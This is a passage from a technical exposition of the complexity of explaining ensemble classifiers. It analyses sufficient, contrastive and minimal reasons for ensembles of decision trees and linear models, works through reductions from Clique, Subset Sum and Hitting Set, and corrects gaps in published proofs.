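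For example, take a graph with n = 3 vertices, a, b and c, and edges from a to b and from b to c. Only the pair a and c has no edge, so r = 1. For k = 2, the ensemble has three pair members, three vertex members and three members that always vote no, and it needs five yes votes out of nine to output 1. Choosing a and b gives 3 + 2 = 5 yes votes, so the output is 1. Choosing a and c loses all three pair votes and leaves 2, so the output is 0. For k = 3, five members always vote no, and the ensemble needs six yes votes out of eleven. It can get at most five, so it outputs 0 on every input, which is correct because the graph has no triangle.

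In general, the ensemble outputs 0 when no vertex is chosen. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the graph has no clique of size k, so CSR is coNP-hard. Changing at most k features can flip the output exactly when the graph has such a clique, so MCR is NP-hard. MSR with a budget of 0 is the problem of deciding whether the empty set is sufficient, so MSR is also coNP-hard.

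Each member fits in a tree with at most five nodes (two tests and three leaves). For tree ensembles on yes/no features, the boundary therefore lies between depth one and depth two. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that the queries remain hard even if every tree must test the features in the same order. A linear model can also represent each member, so the boundary is the same for linear members.

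Settling for a subset-minimal reason, which often saves work on single models, doesn't help here. If a model gives the same output on every input, its only subset-minimal sufficient reason is the empty set, since every other set contains features we could drop. Any method that finds a subset-minimal reason therefore also determines whether the output can ever change, which the clique construction makes hard to decide.

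### Why MSR rises to Sigma-2

Since CSR is in coNP for these ensembles, MSR is in Sigma-2. Bassan and colleagues show that MSR can be as hard as any problem in that class by reducing a problem about formulas to it.

An implicant, the counterpart of a sufficient reason for a formula, is a set of feature values that guarantees that the formula is true. Shortest Implicant Core is the problem of deciding, given a DNF formula, an implicant C and a number k, whether at most k of the values in C already form an implicant. For the formula "(x and y) or (not x)", the values x = 1 and y = 1 form an implicant, but y = 1 is enough, because the second term covers the case where x is 0. A short implicant can therefore depend on several terms at once. Umans proved the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers have since used it to prove other problems hard, including one about directed graphs in *Directed Ear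 Anonymity* (2024). *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) shows that, with k as the parameter, the problem is complete for de Haan and Szeider's class Σ₂ᵖ[k∗], so for each fixed k it is in coNP.

The given implicant C matters because an explanation has to agree with a given input. Without C, the problem would be easier for DNF formulas, since each condition that can be true is already an implicant. Bassan and colleagues note that the version without C is complete for the class GC, which they place strictly below Sigma-2. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022) studies a related query, in which the explanation is a short formula that has to fit a given input. Umans's result on shortest implicants does not carry over directly to that query either, so the paper gives a separate Sigma-2 proof.

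However, C may cover only some of the features, while an input gives a value to every feature, so a sufficient reason can use features outside C. According to Bassan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues overlooked a similar problem in a 2021 paper on DNF classifiers, as did Audemard and colleagues in a 2022 paper on random forests. Both proofs start from a list of clauses and the question of whether k of them contradict each other. Each clause has a selector feature that switches it on, and the model outputs 1 when some switched-on clause is false. All features are 1 in the input. Holding k selectors at 1 is sufficient exactly when those k clauses can't all be true together, so both papers treat a sufficient reason of size k as a choice of k contradictory clauses.

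But a sufficient reason can also fix the original variables. Take the clauses "not x", "x or y" and "x or not y". All three together are contradictory, but any two can be true at once, so with k = 2 the answer to the clause problem is no. Fixing x and the first clause's selector at 1 is nevertheless a sufficient reason of size two, because the first clause is then switched on and false whatever the other features are. The answer to MSR is therefore yes, so the two problems don't match.

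Barceló and colleagues avoided this difficulty for single neural networks by joining k + 1 copies of the formula with AND. Each copy has its own version of the features outside C. A reason with k features includes no outside features from at least one copy, so including outside features gives no advantage. A neural network can represent the joined formula, but the OR construction can't, because an AND of several ORs is no longer a single OR of conditions.

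Bassan and colleagues therefore propose a different repair. They assume that every condition except C is short, and remove the features outside C from the formula. They look for small groups of conditions that together cover every setting of the outside features in a condition, and replace them with conditions that mention only features in C. They claim that this takes polynomial time and leaves the implicants inside C unchanged. For members of constant size, they cite a 2009 result by Dick and colleagues that Shortest Implicant Core stays Sigma-2-hard when the conditions are short.

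The removal step cannot work as claimed unless P = NP. Given any OR of three-feature conditions, we can add one more condition, "c is 1", where c is a new feature, and let C consist of this condition alone. The empty set is an implicant of the longer formula exactly when the original formula is always true. After the removal step, the formula would mention only c, so we could immediately see whether it is always true. The procedure would then solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time. The mistake seems to be in the size of the groups, because the conditions in a group may contain outside features of their own, and covering those can take many more conditions.

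There is also a more general obstacle: an OR of short conditions is not enough for Sigma-2-hardness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Suppose an ensemble computes an OR of three-feature conditions. If the input satisfies one of them, the three features in that condition are a sufficient reason, so the answer to MSR is yes for every budget of three or more. For smaller budgets, there are only about n² sets to try, each with one CSR check. If the input satisfies no condition, a set is sufficient exactly when its fixed values violate every condition. This is easy to check, so MSR is in NP in this case.

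Counting votes, as in the clique construction, gives Sigma-2-hardness. The derivation below starts from the standard Sigma-2-complete problem. Given an OR of three-part conditions on variables x₁ to xₙ and some further variables y, the task is to decide whether some setting of the x variables makes the formula true for every setting of the y variables.

For each xᵢ, the ensemble has two features, pᵢ and qᵢ, which are both 1 in the input. Holding pᵢ at 1 means "xᵢ is true", and holding qᵢ at 1 means "xᵢ is false". The ensemble also has one feature for each y variable, and some alarm features that are all 0 in the input. It outputs 0 exactly when at least one alarm is on and no alarm that is on is blocked. For each i, n + 1 alarms are blocked when pᵢ or qᵢ is 1. One final alarm is blocked when the formula is true with pᵢ in place of "xᵢ" and qᵢ in place of "not xᵢ".

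A majority vote can implement this rule. Each alarm has one member that votes no when the alarm is on and yes otherwise. Each way of blocking an alarm is a condition on at most four features, the alarm and up to three others. For each condition, the ensemble has identical members that vote yes when the condition holds, and there are enough of them to outweigh all the alarms together. Members with a constant vote set the threshold.

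Let the budget be n. A set of n features cannot hold all n + 1 alarms for a given i at 0. If it contains neither pᵢ nor qᵢ, setting both to 0 and turning on a free alarm for i changes the output to 0. A sufficient reason within the budget must therefore contain pᵢ or qᵢ for every i. This uses the whole budget, so the set contains exactly one feature from each pair and nothing else. It therefore describes one setting of the x variables. The other feature in each pair can drop to 0, and the y variables and the final alarm are free. The set is then sufficient exactly when the formula is true for every setting of the y variables. MSR is therefore Sigma-2-hard for ensembles of trees, linear models or neural networks, even if no member tests more than four features.

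## Linear models: hard from two members

Explanation queries remain hard when the size of the members is limited, and for linear members, limiting their number instead doesn't help much either. Taking the number of members, k, as the parameter and letting each member have any size, Bassan and colleagues report that CSR is para-coNP-complete and MCR is para-NP-complete, with hardness from two members, and that MSR is para-Sigma-2-complete, with hardness from five.

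Sorting the weights works for one linear model because each free feature has a worst value that doesn't depend on the other features. With two models there may be no such value, because changing a feature can push one model towards "no" and the other towards "yes". Whether the change helps flip the vote then depends on what the other features contribute to each model's sum.

### Two models and an exact hit

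The proof for CSR uses Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a target T. Each number becomes a feature, which is 1 if we choose the number and 0 if we leave it out. Bassan and colleagues then build two linear models from the same list:

- the under-model votes yes when the chosen numbers add up to less than T;
- the over-model votes yes when they add up to more than T.

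(A summary of this proof appears in the paper beneath the result on member size, but it belongs to the result on the number of members.)

In their definition, an even split counts as yes, so one yes vote out of two is enough. If the total is above or below T, exactly one model votes yes and the ensemble outputs 1. If the total is T, both models vote no and the ensemble outputs 0.

The sixteen subsets of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 have the totals 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24, 26 and 29, some of them more than once. So some subset adds up to 16, but none adds up to 17.

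| Chosen numbers | Total | Output with target 16 | Output with target 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 8 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 13 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 13 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Let the input to explain be all zeros, so the total is 0 and the output is 1. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when no choice of numbers adds up to the target. It is sufficient for a target of 17 but not for 16. CSR is therefore coNP-hard for two linear models.

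For MCR, Bassan and colleagues start from a version of Subset Sum that also fixes how many numbers to choose, and they use this count as the budget d. Their argument has a gap because MCR also allows fewer than d changes. For example, no three of the numbers above add up to 8, but with a target of 8 and a budget of three, choosing 8 alone flips the output. Setting the budget to the number of features closes the gap, because the question is then whether any change can flip the output, which is ordinary Subset Sum. Deciding whether a counterfactual exists is therefore NP-hard, even with no limit on the number of changes.

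As with many small members, this also makes it hard to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason.

With two members, CSR and MCR are hard only when explaining an output of 1. If the output is 0, both models vote no, and a single yes vote would change it. A set is then a sufficient reason for the ensemble exactly when it is one for each model separately, and the smallest change that flips the ensemble is the smallest that flips either model. Sorting solves both problems. This asymmetry is due to the tie rule and disappears with a third member. If the third model always votes yes, the ensemble still outputs 1 unless the total equals T, and no ties can occur. Reversing every vote then gives the same hardness for explaining an output of 0.

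### MSR with five members, three and two

The hardness proof for MSR needs to start from a problem with two opposing kinds of choice, because a sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the free features. Bassan and colleagues use Generalised Subset Sum, which is Sigma-2-complete. Its input is two lists of numbers, A and B, and a target T. The problem is to decide whether we can choose numbers from A so that no choice from B brings the total to exactly T.

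Suppose A contains 3 and 5, B contains 8 and 13, and T is 21. Choosing nothing from A fails because 8 + 13 = 21. Choosing both 3 and 5 fails because 3 + 5 + 13 = 21. Choosing only 3 works because no subset of B sums to the remaining 18.

Unlike MSR, this problem puts no budget on the choice from A. It also discards the numbers in A that we don't choose, whereas in MSR the corresponding features stay free and could still help reach the target. The proof removes these differences one at a time.

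To fix how many numbers are chosen, it adds the same positive amount to every number in A, then appends one copy of that amount for each original number. With an amount of 1, A becomes 4, 6, 1 and 1. We must now choose exactly two numbers from A, and the target becomes 23. Choosing only 3 in the original problem corresponds to choosing 4 and one of the 1s.

To make the leftover numbers harmless, the proof multiplies everything by 2n + 1, where n is the combined length of the two lists, and then adds 1 to each number in A. Here n is 6, so the factor is 13. A becomes 53, 79, 14 and 14, B becomes 104 and 169, and the target becomes 23 × 13 + 2 = 301. When a total is divided by 13, the remainder is now how many of its numbers come from A. The target has remainder 2, so a total that includes a third number from A can't equal it.

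The ensemble has five models and one feature per number. Every feature is 1 in the input, and the budget is two. Two of the models are the under-model and the over-model for the target 301. The third is a gate model that votes yes when at least two features from A are 1. The fourth always votes yes, and the fifth votes yes only on the all-ones input. The ensemble outputs 1 when at least three models vote yes.

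If we hold at most two features at 1 and fewer than two of them are from A, setting all the others to 0 makes the gate vote no and leaves at most two yes votes, so the output changes. A sufficient reason within the budget must therefore consist of two features from A. The gate then always votes yes, and the output can change only if the numbers set to 1 sum to exactly 301. Holding 53 and 14 is sufficient because no combination of the free numbers adds up to the remaining 234. Holding 53 and 79 is not sufficient, because adding 169 brings the total to 301.

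The written proof also contains a slip. It treats the case where all the numbers add up to T as a yes-instance, although choosing all of them would then hit the target whichever features we hold. The slip has no consequences, because this case never arises. After the padding step, A has twice as many numbers as we must choose, so they cannot add up to T. In the example, their sum has remainder 4 and the target has remainder 2.

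Two of the five members are unnecessary. The model that always votes yes and the model that recognises the all-ones input cancel each other out on every input except all-ones. On that input, the gate votes yes and so does either the under-model or the over-model, giving two of the three remaining votes. A majority vote among the under-model, the over-model and the gate therefore gives the same output as the five-member ensemble on every input, so MSR is Sigma-2-hard from three members.

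The threshold seems to be lower still. In *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions*, Grüne and Wulf (2025) study interdiction problems, which ask whether a few elements can block every solution to some other problem. They prove that interdiction is Sigma-2-complete for Subset Sum and many other problems. Their earlier framework, in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023), covered interdiction with a separate weight for each element, whereas the newer result counts every element equally, as MSR does.

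If the elements to block are the numbers in the list, as is natural, this problem is the same as MSR for the under-model and the over-model alone. At the all-zeros input, holding a feature at 0 forbids the corresponding number. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when every way of hitting the target uses at least one forbidden number. With 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, the solutions are {3, 13} and {3, 5, 8}, so forbidding 3 blocks both, and the smallest sufficient reason has one feature. With a target of 13, the solutions are {13} and {5, 8}, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. MSR would then go directly from P for one linear model to Sigma-2-complete for two.

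### How much rests on large weights

Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers can be very large. A hundred numbers have about 10^30 subsets, but if none of the numbers exceeds 255, the subsets have at most 25,501 different totals. We can go through the numbers one at a time and keep a list of the totals reached so far, instead of trying every subset. For 3, 5, 8 and 13, the list grows from {0} to {0, 3}, then to {0, 3, 5, 8}, and ends with the twelve totals above. Chen, Mao and Zhang (2026), in *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost $N^{2d}$ Time*, credit this method to Bellman and give its running time as proportional to nT.

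The same idea works for explanation queries on any k linear models with whole-number weights, as we derive here. Each model has a running sum, so the table records which combinations of the k sums the free features can produce. If no weight exceeds W in absolute value, each sum takes at most nW + 1 values, and filling the table takes about n · (nW + 1)^k steps. For CSR, we check whether any combination in the table changes the vote. For MCR, all features are free, and we also store the fewest changes that lead to each combination. When W is at most a fixed power of n, both queries take polynomial time for each fixed k, and MSR falls from Sigma-2 to NP because we can use the table to check a proposed set of features.

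The step counts for 100 features are as follows.

| Largest weight | Two running sums | Three running sums | Five running sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (4 bits) | 2.3 × 10^8 | 3.4 × 10^11 | 7.6 × 10^17 |
| 255 (8 bits) | 6.5 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 65,535 (16 bits) | 4.3 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^36 |

At a billion steps a second, two models with 8-bit weights take about a minute, and five take some 34 million years. The figure for five is an upper bound that we can lower a good deal. A vote among five changes only if some three members all vote the other way. There are ten ways to pick three members, and each needs only a table over three running sums. The total is then about 1.7 × 10^16 steps, or roughly six months. Memory would still be a problem, since each table needs around two terabytes even at one bit per entry.

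For two models and 100 features, the table becomes as slow as trying all 2^100 settings once the weights reach about 40 bits. The claim that two linear models are already intractable therefore depends on weights with many digits. The same is true of fractional weights, because we can scale them to whole numbers and count the digits those need. Rounding the weights would make the table smaller, but the explanations would then apply to the rounded models, which may vote differently on some inputs.

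Work on integer programming gives sharper bounds. An integer program is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions and minimise a linear function. *On Integer Programming, Discrepancy, and Convolution* (Jansen and Rohwedder, 2018) notes that when the number of conditions is constant, such programs can be solved in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the numbers and not just in their number of digits. MCR can be written in this form, with one program for each group of members whose votes could change the outcome. Each program finds the fewest feature changes that make the whole group vote the other way.

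For d conditions and coefficients up to N, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that solves one ordinary linear program, reads the input, and then takes about N^(2d+ε) further steps, for any constant ε > 0. Unlike in the table, the exponent on the number of features doesn't grow with d. CSR and MCR are therefore FPT in the number of linear models if the weights stay below a constant. Chen and colleagues say that a language model worked out the complete proofs from their ideas and verified the main results in Lean, a proof-checking system. The classification doesn't depend on the new algorithm, though, because an older bound they cite from Eisenbrand and Weismantel, n · (dN)^O(d²), is slower but also leaves the exponent of n fixed.

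With constant weights, even MSR can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, because many features are interchangeable. For example, if all weights are −1, 0 or 1, changing a feature can affect two models in only nine ways, one of which is no effect. A sufficient reason is determined, up to swapping equivalent features, by how many features of each of the other eight kinds it contains. There are at most (n + 1)^8 possibilities, and we can check each one quickly.

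| Weights of the k linear models | CSR and MCR | MSR |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Hard from two models | Sigma-2-hard from three models, apparently from two |
| At most a fixed power of n | XP | In NP for each fixed k |
| At most a constant | FPT | In P for each fixed k |

The number of models still has to be small in the last two rows. The clique construction for many small members used only weights of −1, 0 and 1, and it made all three queries hard by increasing the number of votes.

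### Mixed ensembles

Bassan and colleagues extend their result to ensembles with members of different types and conclude that two linear models are enough to make any such ensemble intractable. This is correct as a worst-case claim. If the under-model and the over-model vote alongside an even number of decision trees, half the trees can always vote yes and half always no, so the linear models decide the outcome. If the number of trees is odd, the extra one can always vote yes, and a single yes from either linear model is again enough.

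A particular mixed ensemble may still be easy to explain. For example, if 50 identical trees vote alongside two linear models, the linear models cannot change the result. Hardness for the class means only that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm handles every ensemble with two linear members.

CSR and MCR can both be solved in polynomial time for one linear model and a fixed number of trees. For CSR, we go through every combination of one path per tree. Each combination fixes the features that its paths test, and the remaining features affect only the linear model, so each of them again has a worst value. For MCR, we count the changes that each combination requires and use the remaining allowed changes on the most important remaining features. The boundary for mixed ensembles of trees and linear models therefore lies between one linear model and two, as it does without trees. If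 the linear models have small weights, we can fill a table of running sums for each combination of paths.

### Stacked ensembles and averaged scores

A stacked ensemble replaces the fixed voting rule with a meta-model, which computes the result from the members' outputs. Bassan and colleagues point out that their hardness results still hold whenever the meta-model can represent a majority vote, as trees, linear models and neural networks all can. For the under-model and the over-model, the meta-model only has to output 1 when at least one of them does, and a decision tree with two tests can do this.

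They leave open how hard the queries can get with each type of meta-model. If the meta-model runs in polynomial time, as all three types do, the upper bounds are the same as for voting, with CSR in coNP, MCR in NP and MSR in Sigma-2. This is because a proposed input or set of features is still a short proof when one more model runs on the members' outputs. The table of running sums also works, because we can apply the meta-model to each combination in it.

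Bassan and colleagues claim that averaging members' scores instead of counting their votes doesn't change the complexity of any explanation query, and they extend the claim to averages of regression models. For linear scores, the claim can't hold unless P = NP. The average of several linear functions is linear, so an ensemble that compares this average with a threshold is a single linear model, however many members it has. Sorting then answers CSR, MCR and MSR. The error is in the step that turns weighted voting into averaging, which multiplies each member's vote by its weight and treats the result as a score that a member of the same type could output. But a linear model's vote jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and a linear score generally can't reproduce that jump.

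Ensembles of logistic regression models usually convert scores into probabilities before averaging, which makes the problem hard again. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve, so when the weights are large, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1 and averaging amounts to voting. Three such models are enough for the subset-sum construction: an under-model, an over-model and one whose probability is always close to 1. Their average is about two thirds when the total misses the target and about one third when it hits.

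## Decision trees: how the cost grows with their number

For any constant number of decision trees, CSR and MCR can be solved in polynomial time, and so can finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. By contrast, CSR and MCR are already hard for two linear models. MSR is NP-hard even for one tree.

The difference comes from the regions on which a model's output is constant. A leaf of a tree covers all inputs that have certain values on the features along its path. We can check whether leaves of two different trees share an input just by comparing the values their paths require. Two linear models divide the inputs into at most four regions, one for each combination of votes, but deciding whether one of these regions contains any input can amount to solving Subset Sum.

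### One tree

The methods for one tree assume that no path tests the same feature twice. If a path does, the repeated test can only go one way, so we can delete it along with the branch that no input reaches.

Ordyniak and colleagues answer CSR for a set S by pruning the tree. They keep only the branch that matches the input x at every test of a feature in S, and keep both branches at all other tests. The remaining leaves are those that inputs agreeing with x on S can reach, so S is a sufficient reason exactly when all of these leaves have the output that the tree gives for x.

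For MCR, each leaf whose output differs from that of x has a conflict set, meaning the features on which the leaf's path requires a different value from the one in x. Changing exactly these features leads to the leaf, and every input that reaches the leaf differs from x on all of them. The smallest conflict set therefore gives the smallest change that flips the output. Ordyniak and colleagues take this result from Barceló and colleagues.

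Conflict sets give a second way to answer CSR. Fixing any feature in a conflict set at its current value makes the corresponding leaf unreachable, so S is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every conflict set.

The discarding procedure finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason with one CSR check per feature. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the tree, so even a tree with a million leaves is manageable.

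### Merging several trees into one

Ordyniak and colleagues handle a fixed number k of trees by merging them into one. They replace each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each root-to-leaf path in the merged tree follows one such path from each original tree, so it determines all k votes, and its leaf is labelled with the majority output. If each original tree has at most m leaves, the merged tree has at most m^k. The methods for one tree then answer the queries in time polynomial in m^k and the number of features, which is polynomial in the input size for each fixed k.

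The merging works the same way under any voting rule. Every member's output is known at each merged leaf, so the label can be computed by a weighted vote, an average of scores or a meta-model.

For example, suppose an ensemble has these three trees:

- Tree 1 tests a. If a is 0, it outputs 0. If a is 1, it tests b and outputs the value of b.
- Tree 2 tests b. If b is 1, it outputs 1. If b is 0, it tests c and outputs the value of c.
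- Tree 3 tests c. If c is 0, it outputs 0. If c is 1, it tests d and outputs the value of d.

The trees compute "a and b", "b or c" and "c and d". Each has three leaves, so there are 27 ways to pick one leaf from each. Fifteen of these are contradictory. For instance, no input can reach both a leaf of tree 1 that requires b to be 1 and a leaf of tree 2 that requires b to be 0. After the contradictory paths are removed, twelve leaves remain, six for each output.

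When all four features are 1, every tree outputs 1, and so does the ensemble. The six leaves with output 0 have the following conflict sets.

| Path to a leaf with output 0 | Conflict set |
|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | a, c |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0 | a, d |
| a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | a, b, c |
| a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 | a, b, d |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | b, c |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 | b, d |

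The smallest conflict sets have two features, so flipping the output takes two changes. The set {a, b} is a sufficient reason because every row contains a or b. The set {a} is not sufficient, since changing b and c flips the output. If the discarding procedure tests a first and then b, it removes both and ends with the subset-minimal reason {c, d}.

Merging also works for numerical features, where a path restricts each feature to an interval instead of a single value. A combination of leaves is contradictory when the intervals for some feature don't overlap.

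### Enumerating only the trees that matter

The merged tree records how every member votes, which is more than CSR and MCR need. With an odd number k of trees, the output changes when (k + 1)/2 of them vote the other way, whatever the others do. An algorithm therefore only has to check every group of (k + 1)/2 trees and every choice of one opposing leaf from each tree in the group. If the paths to these leaves don't contradict each other, the features on which they disagree with x form a contrastive reason. This search finds every smallest contrastive reason, because the changed input must reach opposing leaves in some group of (k + 1)/2 trees.

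In the example, tree 1 has two opposing leaves, tree 2 has one and tree 3 has two. Picking two trees and one opposing leaf from each gives eight pairs, one of them contradictory, instead of 27 combinations. The reduction is greater for large trees. Three trees with 5,000 leaves each can produce a merged tree with up to 1.25 × 10^11 leaves, but they have at most 75 million pairs of opposing leaves. At a billion combinations a second, checking the merged tree would take about two minutes, and checking the pairs would take less than a tenth of a second.

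This roughly halves the exponent but doesn't remove it. For 101 trees with 100 leaves each, there are still about 10^131 combinations to try.

### Why the exponent probably has to grow

If CSR were FPT in the number of trees, the exponent on the size of the trees would be the same for three trees as for a hundred. Ordyniak and colleagues show that Clique would then also be FPT. They reduce from Multicoloured Clique, which is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the number of colours, k. Each vertex of the graph has one of the k colours, no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour.

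The ensemble has one feature per vertex, which is 1 if we choose that vertex. For each of the C(k, 2) = k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colours, it has a tree that votes yes exactly when we choose one vertex of each of the two colours and an edge joins them. Another C(k, 2) − 1 trees always vote no, so the total is 2 · C(k, 2) − 1 and a majority is C(k, 2). The ensemble therefore outputs 1 only if every pair tree votes yes, which means the chosen vertices form a clique with one vertex of each colour.

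To look for a triangle, the ensemble needs three pair trees and two trees that always vote no. It outputs 1 when at least three of the five trees vote yes. The example graph has two red vertices, r and s, one blue vertex, b, and one green vertex, g. Its edges join r to b, b to g, and g to s, so it is a path and contains no triangle. Adding an edge from r to g creates the triangle r, b, g. The table shows the number of yes votes for both graphs.

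| Chosen vertices | Yes votes, path only | Yes votes, with the extra edge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| r, b, g | 2 | 3 |
| s, b, g | 2 | 2 |
| r, s, b, g | 1 | 1 |

With the path alone, no choice of vertices produces three yes votes, so the ensemble always outputs 0. With the extra edge, choosing r, b and g makes it output 1.

The last row depends on a detail that is wrong in the printed proof, where each pair tree tests only the vertices that have an edge to the other colour of the pair. In the path, the red-blue tree would test r and b but not s, and the red-green tree would test s and g but not r. If we chose all four vertices, all three pair trees would then vote yes, although the graph has no triangle. The proof works if each pair tree tests every vertex of its two colours, as in the table. Alternatively, we can first delete vertices that have no neighbour in some other colour,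 since they can't be in the clique, and repeat until no such vertices remain.

When no vertex is chosen, the ensemble outputs 0. As in the clique construction for many small trees, the empty set is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when the graph has no clique of the required kind. CSR is therefore coW[1]-hard, and finding a subset-minimal reason is hard too. MCR is W[1]-hard even if the budget is also small, because choosing the clique changes only k features.

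The earlier construction used many trees with at most five nodes each. In this one, the number of trees depends only on the size of the clique, with 5 trees for a triangle, 11 for a clique of four and 89 for a clique of ten. The size of the trees depends on the graph, because each tree needs one yes leaf for every edge between its two colours.

The number of trees grows with the square of the clique size, so this reduction alone doesn't show that the exponent must be as large as k/2. An algorithm whose exponent grew only with the square root of the number of trees would be consistent with what most researchers believe about Clique.

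Bassan and colleagues use a more compact version, in which each vertex has a binary code and the features are the bits of the codes. For each colour, any setting of the bits picks exactly one vertex, which avoids the problem with untested vertices. They count a tie as a yes, so they need C(k, 2) trees that always vote no instead of C(k, 2) − 1, and a triangle takes six trees. With 1,024 vertices of each colour, the ensemble has 30 features, but each pair tree has about a million leaves.

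### Exact classes for CSR and MCR

The reduction from Clique shows that CSR is at least as hard as the complement of Clique. Bassan and colleagues also give a reduction in the opposite direction, which makes CSR coW[1]-complete. They prune each tree using the held features, as in the method for one tree, and build a graph with one vertex for each remaining leaf whose class differs from the current output. An edge joins two vertices if their leaves belong to different trees and the paths to those leaves don't contradict each other. S fails to be a sufficient reason exactly when the graph has a clique large enough to outvote the other trees.

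Any two paths in a clique are compatible, which is enough for all of them to be compatible at once. If no two paths require different values of a feature, one value satisfies every path that tests it. For numerical features, intervals that overlap in pairs always have a common point.

When the number of trees k is odd, the clique needs (k + 1)/2 vertices. When k is even and ties count as 1, changing the output from 0 to 1 takes k/2 opposing trees, but changing it from 1 to 0 takes k/2 + 1. The printed proof uses k/2 in both cases because it assumes that flipping every leaf reverses the ensemble's output, which is false for ties. For weighted votes, Bassan and colleagues build a separate graph for each group of trees with enough weight to change the result. There are at most 2^k such groups, which an fpt-reduction allows.

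In the three-tree example, holding a and b at 1 removes all opposing leaves from trees 1 and 2, leaving only the two in tree 3. No edge joins these two leaves because they belong to the same tree, so {a, b} is a sufficient reason.

Translating CSR into Clique also makes it possible to use existing heuristics. Bassan and colleagues point out that effective ones exist for Clique, and that one could run them on these graphs instead of trying every combination of leaves.

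Bassan and colleagues also show that MCR is in W[P], but its exact class is unknown. MCR is hard to classify because it also limits the number of changed features, and this limit can be much larger than the number of trees. Even with two trees, flipping the vote can take 200 changes if their paths are long.

Bassan and colleagues show that MCR is in W[P] by building a circuit with one input variable per leaf and looking for a solution with k of these variables true, one for each tree. The circuit checks that the paths are compatible and that the votes change the output, then counts the changed features. Counting up to a large budget takes a circuit whose depth grows with the budget, which W[P] allows but W[1] and W[2] do not. They describe the same obstacle for other problems in which a total can be much larger than the parameter, such as finding k vertices that together touch at least a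 given number of edges.

The uncertainty about MCR has little effect on what we can compute. Both queries have an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to k, and an FPT algorithm for either would be very surprising.

### The smallest sufficient reason

MSR is NP-complete even for a single tree, so it remains hard after the ensemble is merged into one large tree. Ordyniak and colleagues prove the NP-completeness with a short reduction from Hitting Set. Given a collection of sets and a number d, the task in Hitting Set is to find at most d elements that include at least one from every set.

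Each element becomes a feature. The tree outputs 1 exactly when the features set to 1 form one of the given sets, and the input to explain is all zeros, with output 0. A set of features is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when it contains at least one element of every given set. Suppose the sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Holding a at 0 rules out {a, b} and {a, c}, but setting only b and c to 1 still gives output 1. Holding both a and b at 0 rules out all three sets, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. The number of nodes in the tree is at most about twice the number of sets times the number of features, which is small enough for the reduction.

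With the number of trees as the parameter, MSR is therefore para-NP-hard, with hardness starting at one tree.

The problem is nevertheless in XNP. Bassan and colleagues prove this with a duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. A set S is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If some contrastive reason has no feature in S, we can change the output while holding all of S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S form a contrastive reason. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that hits every contrastive reason.

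We only need to hit the subset-minimal contrastive reasons, since every other contrastive reason contains one of them. For a fixed number of trees, we can list all the subset-minimal ones. When features are yes/no, we must change every feature in a subset-minimal contrastive reason to flip the output, because otherwise a smaller set would do. The changed input reaches a leaf of the merged tree that gives the other output. That leaf's conflict set contains only changed features and is itself a contrastive reason, so it must contain all of them. The conflict sets of the merged tree therefore include every subset-minimal contrastive reason.

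In the three-tree example, the contrastive reasons are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. No single feature hits all four, and the only pairs that do are {a, b} and {c, d}, so these are the two smallest sufficient reasons. The duality also works in the other direction. The smallest sets that hit both {a, b} and {c, d} are exactly the four contrastive reasons.

For a fixed number of trees, the list of conflict sets has polynomial length. Deciding whether at most d features hit all of them is in NP, so one call to a SAT solver can answer it. The formula has one condition per conflict set, requiring at least one of its features to be held, and one condition limiting the number of held features to d. Binary search over d finds the minimum with few calls.

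For five linear models, MSR is Sigma-2-hard, and no such translation exists under the usual assumptions. A contrastive reason for these models does not correspond to a leaf from a short list, and the number of minimal contrastive reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Bassan and colleagues say that such problems can require exponentially many solver calls in the worst case.

A single solver call can still involve a large problem. Two trees with 512 leaves each have at most 262,144 conflict sets, but eight trees with 128 leaves each may have too many to write down. If an approximately smallest reason is good enough, we don't need a solver. Repeatedly picking the feature that hits the most remaining conflict sets gives a sufficient reason at most 1 + ln N times as large as the smallest, where N is the number of conflict sets. For N = 262,144, this standard worst-case bound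 is about 13.

A sufficient reason for a single tree must use values from the given input. We can instead ask for any d feature values that force the tree to output 1, with no input given. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem unless FPT = W[1], but they could not determine whether it is NP-hard. Because the values can be chosen freely, a solution could steer every input away from the part of the tree that encodes a hard question. To prevent this, their reduction from Clique uses about 2^k copies of that part. The resulting tree is small enough for an fpt-reduction but too large for a polynomial-time one when k can grow.

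### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

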